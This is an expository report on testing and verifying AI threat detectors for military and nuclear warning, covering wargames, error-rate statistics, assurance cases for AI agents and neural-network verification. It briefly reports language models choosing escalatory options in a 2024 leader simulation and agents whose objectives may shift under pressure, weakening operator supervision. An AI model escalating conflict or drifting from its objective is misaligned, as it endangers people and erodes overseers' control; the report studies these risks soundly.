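Wargames let researchers watch people make decisions in a simulated crisis. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the research institute RAND, describes a game about a future conflict in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous weapons. In the game, the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. A single game can show that such an outcome is plausible, but not how likely it is.

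Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a much larger series of war games, with 580 players, for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). They varied whether teams had a weakness in their own nuclear command systems and whether they could attack the other side's. Uncertainty about their own systems did not generally drive players to strike first, which counts against the simplest version of the argument that unreliable technology causes panic. Players who could attack the enemy's command system were strongly inclined to do so. This fits the concern about counterforce better than the concern about false alarms.

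The response to a shoot-down may depend on whether anyone dies. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg found that players escalated less after losing a drone than after losing an aircraft with a crew. Escalation may therefore be easier to contain when a false alarm leads a battery to destroy a drone than when it leads to deaths, as in the *Vincennes* incident.

The most direct test would be to give players an AI warning of attack and vary whether it was correct, but none of these games did this. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft identification experiments did vary whether AI advice was correct, but not in a crisis with a rival who could respond. Simulations in which language models play national leaders test the models' decisions rather than threat detection. SIPRI notes that the models in one 2024 simulation often chose escalatory options.

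### Could better detection make a crisis safer?

AI could also reduce the danger. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes workshops at which specialists disagreed widely about AI's effects, and some expected better intelligence to make miscalculation less likely. With fewer false alarms, bomber crews would start their engines less often. If a learned detector cut serious false alarms from one a year to one every ten years without missing more attacks, every later check would have fewer false alarms to catch.

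A more sensitive detector also provides stronger evidence when it reports nothing. State A's officials put the probability of an attack at 50 per cent after the false alarm. If they then consult a second, independent detector that would catch 80 per cent of attacks, and it reports nothing, their estimate falls to about 17 per cent. If the detector would catch 99 per cent, the estimate falls to 1 per cent. Officials in 1979 used the same reasoning when the satellites failed to confirm an attack, and a more sensitive second detector would have given them stronger evidence that the alarm was false.

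That benefit depends on knowing the detection rate in a real attack, when the enemy may use new missiles or interfere with the sensors. A detector that catches 99 per cent of launches in tests but 80 per cent in war would give its users too much confidence. Officials must also be willing to trust a system that shows no missiles when another system shows them.

The argument that AI gives commanders more time to decide is weaker for missile warning than it appears. Better software may detect a faint launch earlier and process the data faster, but it cannot shorten the time a missile takes to rise above the radar's horizon, which accounts for much of the wait for radar confirmation. Commanders may also use any time they gain to act earlier instead of thinking longer. The Pentagon's AI strategy makes that a realistic possibility because it emphasizes the risks of moving too slowly.

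Better surveillance could support restraint by showing leaders that a rival's missiles are still in their garrisons, but the same images would also show where to strike them. The rival's reaction depends on how many of its weapons would survive a strike, so better detection may calm a crisis between two large nuclear powers but worsen one in which a side has only a few launchers.

The table sets out what each argument has to assume.

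| Argument | Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI raises the risk | Learned detectors err more in war than in ordinary tests | Experiments with radar, thermal and acoustic detectors support this, but none used missile-warning data |
| | People act on some of the errors | Experiments with cadets and radiologists, and the Chinese ship episode |
| | Faster detection leads to faster action | Exercises with targeting software and one RAND wargame |
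| | A rival mistakes a precaution for an attack | Able Archer is a disputed example without AI |
| AI lowers the risk | Learned detectors raise fewer false alarms without missing more attacks | Simulations of simple signals, and suppliers' claims without figures |
| | Leaders receive the time that faster detection saves | No direct test |
| | Officials believe a detector that reports no attack | They did in 1979, when tensions were low |
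| | The rival does not fear for its own weapons | No direct test with AI-based surveillance |

There is fairly good evidence that AI makes errors and that people act on them, but the evidence that such errors would lead to nuclear war is much weaker, because that outcome depends on how governments behave in crises that have rarely happened. In missile warning, a machine-learning detector could plausibly lower the risk if officers knew its error rates and used it alongside separate satellite and radar assessments. The more immediate danger is in everyday intelligence work, where thousands of people can use a chatbot and no rule requires a second source before aircraft take off.

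## How much testing would show that errors are rare

Officers can know a warning system's error rate only if somebody has measured it, and rare errors take a long time to measure. Testers need only weeks to measure the rate of a detector that raises a false alarm every day. If it raises one every ten years, they usually have to draw their conclusions from a test in which it made no errors.

### The rule of three

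Suppose a detector has the same probability *p* of an error on every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without an error is

(1 − p)^n

An error-free test does not prove that *p* is zero, but it makes high values implausible. By convention, testers rule out every value of *p* that would produce an error-free test less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value that remains makes the expression equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

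n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

and since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when *p* is small,

p ≈ 3/n

The *rule of three* states that after *n* independent trials without an error, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. To support a claim that a detector errs at most once in a million decisions, testers need about 3 million error-free trials. The rule also applies to time, so to support a claim of at most one false alarm in ten years, they need about 30 years without one.

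A single false alarm during the test raises the required length from 30 years to about 47, and two raise it to 63. Even a detector with a true rate of one false alarm every 20 years, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30 years without one.

The trials also have to be independent. A phone on one of the Ukrainian poles that classifies one window of sound per second makes 3 million decisions in 35 days. But a motorbike that takes 20 seconds to pass fills 20 windows with much the same sound, and a quiet night fills thousands. Those 35 days may contain only a few hundred distinct events that could have caused an error.

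Only trials with a real threat can show how often a system misses threats. Detecting 60 out of 60 drones would support a claim that the system detects at least 95 per cent of them, and detecting 300 out of 300 would support a claim of at least 99 per cent. Ukraine's defenders can gather data on that many drones, but nobody can test a nuclear warning system on 300 real attacks.

### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

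In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long software such as aircraft controls would have to be tested against a target failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A program that just met the target would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years.

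One false alarm in ten years is a target about 100,000 times less strict, so testing a warning system to that standard is slow but perhaps feasible. Testing is hopeless for the outcome that matters most, a false alarm that gets past every check and leads to a missile launch. To show by testing alone that this happens less than once in 10,000 years, a government would need 30,000 years without such a launch.

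Engineers often try to reach such levels by combining separate systems, but they then have to show that the systems fail independently. In the earlier example of two missile-warning sensors, a correlation of only 0.01 made double false alarms about ten times as frequent, at one in 250 years. It would take 750 years of observation to show that they are rarer than that. Butler and Finelli make the same argument about programs that separate teams write for the same task. They cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 such programs processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Evidence that sensors fail independently therefore has to come mainly from their design, such as the use of separate computers and communications links.

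Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an error-free test implies about the future. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees no failure for a time *t*₀, the probability of no failure for a further time *t* is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So a detector that has gone 30 years without a false alarm has a 50% chance of going another 30 without one. It also has a 25% chance of a false alarm in the next ten years, even though it has just passed the test for one false alarm in ten years.

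Finding and repairing faults does not remove the difficulty, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a command-and-control system, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size. This warning applies even more to retraining a learned detector.

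Their practical advice is to design the rest of the system so that it doesn't need extreme reliability from one piece of software. British nuclear guidelines of the time, for example, did not let designers assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, which pushed them towards separate safety mechanisms. The equivalent in missile warning is a rule that no single detector can cause a launch.

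The amount of testing needed also depends on what the detector replaces. In *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the National Academies expect users to judge AI against the performance they had before it. That standard is fair if somebody measured the old system's error rate, but otherwise the testers don't know the error rate of either system.

### What copies, faster replay and earlier evidence can save

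Testers can run many copies of a detector at once. Thirty detectors at 30 sites produce 30 years of operation in one year, provided the sites differ. If all 30 get data from the same satellite, a network without random steps gives the same output 30 times, and the testers learn nothing from the extra copies. Even separate sites can all have a mild winter in the same year, which leaves the detectors untested in harsh winter weather. A cause of error that arises once a decade, such as an unusual angle between the Sun and a bank of cloud, may not occur during the test.

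Testers can save more time by replaying recordings faster than real time. At a millisecond per recording, a computer can process 3 million in 50 minutes. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers also have to decide whether each answer was right, which often takes much longer than running the program. At ten seconds per recording, labelling 3 million would take one person about four working years. False alarms are quicker to count than misses because every alarm is an error in recordings known to contain no drones. Replay cannot test conditions missing from the archive, and old recordings may come from sensors that nobody uses any more.

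Evidence from before the test, such as a supplier's record, can help too. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all *n* earlier products met their target, and the assessor had no opinion beforehand, the next product has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of meeting its target. After eight successes that probability is 90 per cent, and that assumes the new product resembles the old ones.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) combines such beliefs with test results using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only what they can defend, for instance "we are 90 per cent sure that the software meets its design target". The calculation then finds the set of beliefs that fits this statement and least supports the claim.

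Suppose a detector is designed to make one error in 10 million decisions, and the buyer wants 95 per cent confidence that it makes no more than one in a million. If the buyer is 90 per cent confident before testing that the detector meets its design target, the formula requires about 830,000 error-free trials, compared with 3 million under the rule of three. If the buyer is only 50 per cent confident, it requires 3.3 million, so the earlier evidence does not reduce the testing needed. Any reduction depends on strong confidence before the test, which is hard to justify for a learned detector in conditions that its developers have not sampled.

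The method also shows why testers should record false alarms and misses separately. In one of Salako and Muhammad's cases, a single error of known type reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. An assessor who knows only that some error occurred can regain confidence. Knowing less about the error therefore makes the software look better, and Salako and Muhammad call such conclusions "dangerously optimistic". The case is extreme because the assessor has not ruled out that one type of error almost never happens in good software. If the assessor can justify a lower limit on how often each type occurs, a finite number of successes is enough to restore confidence. A simpler reason to count a threat detector's errors separately is that a wasted trip and a missed missile have very different consequences.

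### Trials that resemble use

The rule of three bounds the error rate only for the mix of conditions in the test. So before counting trials, testers need to write down the operating conditions: which drones, at what distances, in what wind, beside what kinds of road, and with how old a microphone.

Even ten factors with four values each give more than a million combinations, which is too many to test. Software testers often cover only every pair of values from different factors, which takes a few dozen well-chosen tests. This is a good way to discover that the detector fails when rain coincides with a worn microphone, but it cannot measure an error rate because it gives rare and common combinations equal weight.

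A representative test set, which samples conditions by how often they occur, contains few recordings of rare conditions. If heavy snow accounts for one night in 1,000, a set of 10,000 recordings contains about ten from snowy nights. Ten correct answers rule out only error rates above 26 per cent. Testers can instead collect 3,000 recordings in snow, which would rule out error rates above one in 1,000 there if the system made no errors, and then give that result a weight of one in 1,000 in the overall error rate. They should also report the result for snow separately, because an enemy can choose to attack on a snowy night.

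Developers must also not have access to the test recordings. Suppose they try 20 versions of a detector on the same 3,000 recordings, and every version has a true error rate of one in 1,000. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of making no errors. If the results are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one version makes no errors, and the developers will choose that version. Versions tested on the same recordings tend to make the same errors, which lowers the figure, but reusing a test set still favours versions that did well by chance.

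A buyer can prevent this by keeping a sealed test set and using it only once for each release. The set has to come from different days, places and flights than the training data. Armed forces may have an advantage here. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) notes that the US Defense Department has sensitive mission data that it may be unable to share with contractors. Such data make a good sealed test because contractors can't train their models on them.

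### A model of the operating conditions

Wiesbrock's September 2026 paper, cited earlier for its example of cats and dogs, offers a systematic way to build a representative test. Its main example is a camera system that looks for obstacles in front of a driverless train. The method has five steps:

1. The testers list everything that can appear in a scene, such as track, signals, roads, weather and vehicles, and divide each property into classes. Rain, for example, can be heavy, light or absent.
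2. They record how common each class is, ignoring all the others. Weather services can supply the figures for rain and wind, and railway institutes those for types of line.
3. They describe how the properties depend on each other. Some dependencies are strict, such as no snow in hot weather. Others are loose, such as warmer air around midday, and the testers set how loose.
4. An algorithm finds a joint distribution that keeps the frequencies from step 2 and fits the dependencies from step 3 as closely as possible. The testers never have to fill in a probability for every combination.
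5. A computer draws scenes from this distribution and makes them concrete. A "fast" vehicle might become one travelling at 87 kilometres an hour. A simulator can then turn each scene into images for the detector.

The paper also shows how to calculate the size of the test. Let *p*₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and *p* the rate that the developers expect. The number of cases must be at least

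n = (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are both 1.645 if the testers accept a 5 per cent risk of rejecting a good system and a 5 per cent risk of passing a bad one. For a limit of one failure in 1,000 and an expected rate of half that, *n* is about 31,500, and the system passes with up to 22 failures. The rule of three requires only 3,000 cases, but a system this good would fail that test more often than not.

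A low average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that misses light-skinned people on the track once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million. If the groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which could satisfy a contract that limits only the average. The model lets testers fix one property, draw scenes for that group alone and check its error rate against the limit. An air-defence buyer could test scenes containing airliners separately in the same way.

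If tests already exist, the testers can sort them into the model's classes and reweight the results, which takes less work than starting again. They then have to recalculate the statistical uncertainty, and reweighting cannot provide results for a class that has no tests.

The AI-LOK research project used a rudimentary model of this kind to generate test scenes for a railway detector, but the method has not yet been thoroughly tried on a concrete AI system. Step 2 is the weak point for military use, because nobody can look up or count how often an enemy will use its next tactic. Weather, traffic and chainsaws have stable frequencies that can be found this way, so the method suits estimating false alarms. For misses, it is safer to test each known drone and route separately and report the worst results than to average them with invented weights.

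### From recordings to the first crews

No single kind of test covers everything, so the table shows a sensible sequence of tests for a new acoustic drone detector, from the cheapest to the closest to real use.

| Stage | What testers do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Run sealed recordings through the software | Error rates in conditions that somebody has recorded |
| Simulation | Mix engine noise with wind and traffic along invented flight paths | Failures in rare or dangerous combinations |
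| Hardware in the loop | Play sounds into the real microphone and phone | Distortion, overheating, lost data and delays |
| Field range | Fly drones past the poles at measured distances | Detection rates by distance and weather |
| Red team | Ask specialists to evade or trigger the detector | Weaknesses that an enemy could use |
| Silent operation | Connect live poles but hide the alarms from crews | False alarms in real surroundings |
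| Limited release | Send alarms to a few crews | What crews do with the alarms |

The simulation also needs testing. Testers can recreate flights that they have already recorded, feed both versions to the detector and compare its scores and errors. A stricter check is to use the simulation to predict the results of a field trial before it takes place. If the simulation predicts that the detector will miss 5 per cent of drones at two kilometres and it misses 20 per cent, the simulated drones are too easy to hear. Running a million simulated flights would make the sampling error tiny but would not reduce the simulator's own error. A simulator that is accurate in light rain may still be inaccurate in snow.

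Field trials are more realistic but small. Showing 95 per cent detection in five kinds of weather takes 300 flights without a miss, 60 in each. One successful demonstration is weak evidence, because by the exact version of the formula it rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, criticise the Pentagon's technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9, on similar grounds. A system can reach level 7 with a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

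If a red team fools the detector on its third attempt, it has proved that a weakness exists, but its success rate does not measure how often the enemy will find that weakness. If the team fails, the result depends on its skill and the time it had, as well as on the detector.

Silent operation, in which detectors run but nobody acts on their alarms, is the best source of false-alarm rates. A thousand pole-mounted detectors provide 83 years of operation in a month, and their errors don't hurt anyone.

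When the detector and the existing system disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so testers can find errors by examining those cases. Testers still have to examine some cases in which neither system reported a drone, to find drones that both missed.

Once crews act on the alarms, it becomes harder to tell whether an alarm was correct. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a car that brakes after a warning. The safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Similarly, an aircraft that turns away after a radio warning may have been hostile or lost. Testers should therefore measure error rates mainly during silent operation and use the limited release to study the crews.

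Missile-warning software can go through most of these stages. Hundreds of space launches a year, along with missile tests, give the satellites real rocket plumes to detect, and new software can run alongside the old without issuing warnings for as long as both receive the data. No test range can stage a mass attack with new missiles and jammed sensors, so for that case testers have only simulation and a few partial checks of the simulation.

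In the United States, contractors, development testers and operational testers usually run separate test phases with different aims. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* says their results are difficult to combine and argues that AI cannot go through the phases just once, as older equipment could. If a red team finds a weakness and the developers retrain the network, the earlier phases will have tested a different version of the detector.

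### When test results expire

A test result applies to one version of the software, with certain sensors, against an enemy who behaves in certain ways. Retraining, a new sensor or an unannounced change in the enemy's equipment can each make the result obsolete. Browne and Bailey warn that a system that was ready at deployment can become "un-ready" later.

Old test results may still have some value after conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much for a driverless car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In its example, the assessor is 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off because more winter driving cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe.

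This credit applies only if there is good reason to think that the new conditions are no worse, so it would not apply to a detector moved from desert to snow. The calculation also assumes that the car's software stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. The cautious course is to treat a retrained detector as new, while reusing the sealed recordings, the range and the simulator. Each reuse makes the recordings a little less independent of development, so testers need to keep adding new ones.

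Frequent updates may leave no time to gather the evidence. Even if testers had the full 30 days that the Pentagon allows for getting a new commercial model to troops, they would need to test about 365 copies in independent surroundings to support a claim of one false alarm in ten years. Waiting for errors in service is not an adequate substitute, because if an update raised the rate from one false alarm in ten years to one a year, the first would take a year, on average, to appear.

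Buyers can instead write expiry conditions into the approval. Approval of the drone detector might lapse after any retraining, a change of microphone, the discovery of a new engine type or six months without a new check. Kroll and Berzins ask how users can know when a data set has gone out of date, because conditions may change slowly or suddenly. With a six-month limit, someone at least has to recheck the detector to keep it approved, even if nobody has noticed a change.

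### Assurance cases and AI agents

An *assurance case* connects test results to a decision to use a system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. The *claim* is what must be true, the *evidence* is what testers observed, and the *argument* is the reason the evidence supports the claim about the system in use.

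For the drone detector, the claim might be that a pole raises at most one false alarm a year in villages with moderate wind. The evidence could be that 36 poles each ran for a month without a false alarm, a total of three years of operation. The argument would be that these poles had the same software and microphones as the rest and stood in typical villages during a typical month. If they all stood in empty fields, the argument would fail, even though the claim and the evidence could both look sound. Kroll and Berzins wrote in 2022 that assurance cases for AI were still ad hoc.

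Richard and colleagues examine this weakness in AI agents, such as those of the Pentagon's Agent Network. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, which fall into four groups. They conclude that agents weaken all eight.

| Group | What testers assume | Why an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | The range of behaviour has limits that testers can describe | The agent works out its own steps towards a goal |
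| | Testers can describe the inputs | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| | The connections to other systems are fixed | It may gain tools or further agents after approval |
| Stability | Repeated runs behave alike | A variation in one step becomes the input to the next |
| | Test results stay valid until somebody changes the system | The agent's stored memory changes during use |
| | The objective stays the same | It may shift under operational pressure |
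| Composability | Parts that work separately also work together | Valid outputs from several agents can conflict |
| Supervisability | An operator can follow and correct the system | Delegation and speed leave less time to intervene |

Small error rates also compound over long chains of steps. If an agent takes 20 steps, gets each one right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it gets the whole chain right 82 per cent of the time.

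The study explicitly excludes classical machine learning, rule-based systems, and chatbots that answer once and retain nothing. Its conclusions therefore do not transfer directly to a drone classifier or a missile-warning network. A classifier with fixed parameters does not store memories or choose its sources, and it gives the same answer to the same recording, so it satisfies several of the assumptions that agents weaken. Like agents, though, it can encounter unfamiliar inputs, and its test results can go out of date. The study rests on documents, interviews and reasoning rather than experiments with military agents, so it identifies where the argument can fail but not how often it does. It leaves an assessment of supervisability to later research.

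Richard and colleagues conclude that broad claims about an agent system lack support, but narrower ones may be possible as test methods mature. If an agent looks for threats in intelligence reports, for example, developers could restrict it to a fixed list of databases and use software to block certain actions. Testers could check every step instead of only the final answer, and repeat each task to measure how much the results vary. Some evidence would still come only from use, so they treat the decision to field an agent as "a continuing act", with an expiry condition for each piece of evidence and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty.

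## What can be proved before use and checked during use

A test covers only the inputs that occur in it, however long it lasts, whereas formal verification can cover every input in a defined set, including ones that nobody will ever record.

### Proof, counterexample or no answer

To verify a neural network, engineers first state a property, which is a claim that the output stays within given limits for every input in a given set. For the drone classifier, the claim might be that one recording of a Shahed still raises an alarm if each tone becomes slightly louder or quieter. There are infinitely many such versions of the recording, so no program can try them all. A verifier instead calculates limits that the classifier's score cannot cross, or searches for an input that breaks the property. It returns a proof, a counterexample or, if it runs out of time, no answer.

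Here is a network small enough to verify by hand. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are the loudness of an engine's two strongest tones.

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂

The "max" step, called a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and is common in neural networks. The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds 0.3. For a recording with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.4, the score is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, so the alarm sounds.

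Suppose each loudness may change by up to 0.1. The simplest method, *interval bounds*, carries the whole range through the network:

1. x₁ lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. Their sum, and therefore h₁, lies between 1.0 and 1.4.
3. Their difference, and therefore h₂, lies between 0.2 and 0.6.
4. The score lies between 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 and 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2.

The lower limit is above 0.3, which proves that the alarm sounds for every recording in the set.

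If each loudness may change by up to 0.15, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 0.2. That is below the threshold, but it does not disprove the property, because the calculation combined the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ to be 0.65, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 0.95. No recording has both. If the verifier splits the set in two at x₁ = 0.8, the lower limit is 0.35 in each half, so the property holds.

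The property is false for changes of up to 0.3. With x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.1, the score is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and the detector misses the drone. Developers may learn more from this counterexample than from a proof, because it gives them a specific input to examine.

Splitting makes verification slow. Each ReLU either passes on its input or outputs zero, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Modern verifiers reduce the splitting by tracking how neurons depend on the same inputs, as h₁ and h₂ both depend on x₁. In the example with changes of 0.15, this gives the exact lower limit, 0.5, without splitting.

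### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on some of the problems closest to threat detection.

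| Network | Parameters | Property | Proofs | Counter-examples | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice stays within limits for whole ranges of flight data | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | Label survives small changes | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Cut-down YOLO object detector | Far fewer than the original | At least one box still marks the same object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
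| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Label survives small brightness changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives tiny brightness changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, is large enough for many military sensors. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, since the verifier resolved every VGG-16 problem but failed to resolve more than a third of the problems for much smaller transformers. Difficulty also depends on the size of the input set and the kind of calculation inside the network.

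The participants chose the problems, removing some for being too easy and picking others for being hard, so the 94 per cent is not the share of real detectors that engineers could verify. In one set that deliberately included hard cases, the winner settled 38 of 60.

Verifiers are software, and some gave wrong answers. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems without a recorded error. Its two developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any rival. Those proofs may be correct, but the designers of that set had removed most problems with counterexamples, so it is unlikely to reveal false claims of proof. Ladner and colleagues want every verifier eventually to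 output a proof that other software can check.

Training a network so that verifiers can prove things about it makes it less accurate. One problem set used networks trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network meant to withstand changes of 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel value classified 83.5 per cent of the unaltered photographs correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66.0 per cent would still be classified correctly after any such change. For a network meant to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Ordinary networks classify well over 95 per cent of the unaltered photographs correctly. A buyer who insists on a proof may therefore get a detector that makes many more mistakes on unaltered inputs.

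These methods are far from working on the large language models now used in intelligence work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that quantitative safety guarantees are not yet common or practical for the most capable AI systems. It also describes the more modest approach of proving properties of the ordinary software around a model. For example, engineers might be able to prove that an AI agent's software cannot send a message to a weapons network, even if they cannot prove that the agent will always interpret a report correctly.

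### No formula for a missile

All the stability properties in the table have the same form. Let *x* be a test image and ε the largest change allowed in any pixel value. The property is

label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel value *i*

A computer can work with this statement because it contains only numbers. Nobody can write a similar statement for "the output is 'missile' whenever the image shows a missile", because that would require a formula over pixels or radar returns that separates missiles from everything else. Engineers have no such formula, and would use it as the detector if they did.

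A stability proof can therefore be correct but of little use. If a classifier labels an image of an airliner as a bomber, a verifier may prove that it gives the same wrong label to every slightly altered version of that image. A program that never raised an alarm would also pass every stability test, because its output would never change.

The proof also covers only images that are nearly identical to the ones engineers chose. If a drone turns by ten degrees, many pixels change by far more than 2/255, so the proof does not cover the new image. Some researchers verify physical changes instead of pixel changes, but these are also tiny. In a competition problem set about indoor robots, α,β-CROWN proved that the label stayed the same after a camera movement in 93 of 100 cases. Typical movements were 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

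Another way around the problem is to have a second network produce the images. In one problem set, one network draws a road scene with a car at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks that the estimate matches the request across whole ranges of distances and surroundings. α,β-CROWN proved this in 8 of the 21 problems and found counterexamples in 12. The property concerns a real quantity, distance, but the proof applies only to pictures that the first network can draw, so it doesn't cover snow if that network never learned to draw it.

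Specifications are much easier to write when the inputs have a physical meaning. The collision-avoidance networks receive five numbers about the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can state what advice is acceptable. An air-defence classifier that receives speed, height and direction could be required to obey a rule such as "never label an object slower than 300 metres per second as an anti-radiation missile". Proving that the classifier always obeys this rule would rule out one kind of fatal error for every possible track. The proof would not protect an aircraft whose speed the radar had measured wrongly, and an enemy who learned the rule might build a slower missile.

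### Capping false alarms without a noise model

*Conformal calibration*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, guarantees a limit on the false-alarm probability of any detector. Unlike the formula for a constant-false-alarm-rate radar, it does not require a model of the noise.

Engineers run the detector on 999 recordings without a drone and set the threshold at the highest score. Then a new recording without a drone arrives. Suppose it is *exchangeable* with the others, which means that every order of the 1,000 recordings is equally likely. Each recording then has the same chance of having the highest score, so the new one exceeds all the others with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. ("At most" allows for ties.) If engineers set the threshold at the *k*-th highest of *n* scores instead, the false-alarm probability is at most

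k / (n + 1)

This cap is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 999 recordings, there is a 5 per cent chance that their particular threshold has a false-alarm probability above 3 in 1,000. If they collect 9,999 recordings and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score, the cap is the same, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the false-alarm probability is above about 1.6 in 1,000, rather than 3 in 1,000.

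The cap on false alarms does not depend on the quality of the detector, and it does not limit how many drones the detector misses. A program that assigned scores at random would also raise a false alarm at most once in 1,000 recordings, but it would miss 99.9 per cent of drones.

Exchangeability is a strong condition. If the 999 recordings are consecutive one-second windows, they cover less than 17 minutes, and a recording from the next morning is not exchangeable with them. Distribution shift breaks the guarantee in the same way. Suppose engineers calibrate the detector in winter, and in spring chainsaws run in 10 per cent of the windows. If 5 per cent of chainsaw windows score above the threshold, the overall false-alarm probability is

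0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059

or almost six times the cap. If a share *q* of new recordings comes from conditions missing from the calibration set, and nothing else is known about them, the cap rises to 0.001 × (1 − *q*) + *q*. One unfamiliar recording in 100 is enough to raise it from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent.

Engineers can recalibrate with recent recordings, but these must be free of threats. If one of the 999 contains a drone that nobody noticed, its score may become the new threshold, and the detector will then miss most drones. Using the tenth-highest score as the threshold makes the method less sensitive to a single such mistake.

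### From measured errors to a guarantee for a whole system

Engineers can also measure how often a vision system errs and then prove something about the machine that uses it. This avoids the need for a formula over pixels. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, do this in three steps, with sponsorship from the US Air Force's research laboratory:

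1. They divide the machine's possible positions into tiles, record what the vision system reports in each tile, and calculate a range for the probability of each report. The result is a map of all possible movements, with a lowest and highest probability for each.
2. A program called a model checker finds the combination of probabilities within these ranges that is worst for safety. This gives a minimum probability that the machine completes its task safely.
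3. They collect new data in the place where the machine will work and calculate how likely it is that the true probabilities there still lie within the ranges.

The guarantee has two levels. For example, the map might have a 75 per cent probability of being valid in the new place and, if it is valid, the machine would succeed at least 69 per cent of the time.

In a simulated task, an agent had to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. The guaranteed minimum success rate was 69 per cent from the farthest starting point and 84 per cent from the nearest. These figures are cautious; in a related comparison, the agent succeeded in every trial, although the guaranteed minimum was 58 per cent.

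The check on new data separated familiar from changed conditions. Four data sets from the original environment had validity scores between 0.65 and 0.78, and ten from environments with a large error in the estimates all scored zero. But Peper and colleagues left out smaller errors because they could not clearly label those environments as familiar or changed. In the mildest case they kept, the agent already failed about half the time. The experiment therefore does not show whether the check detects modest changes, which a military user is most likely to overlook.

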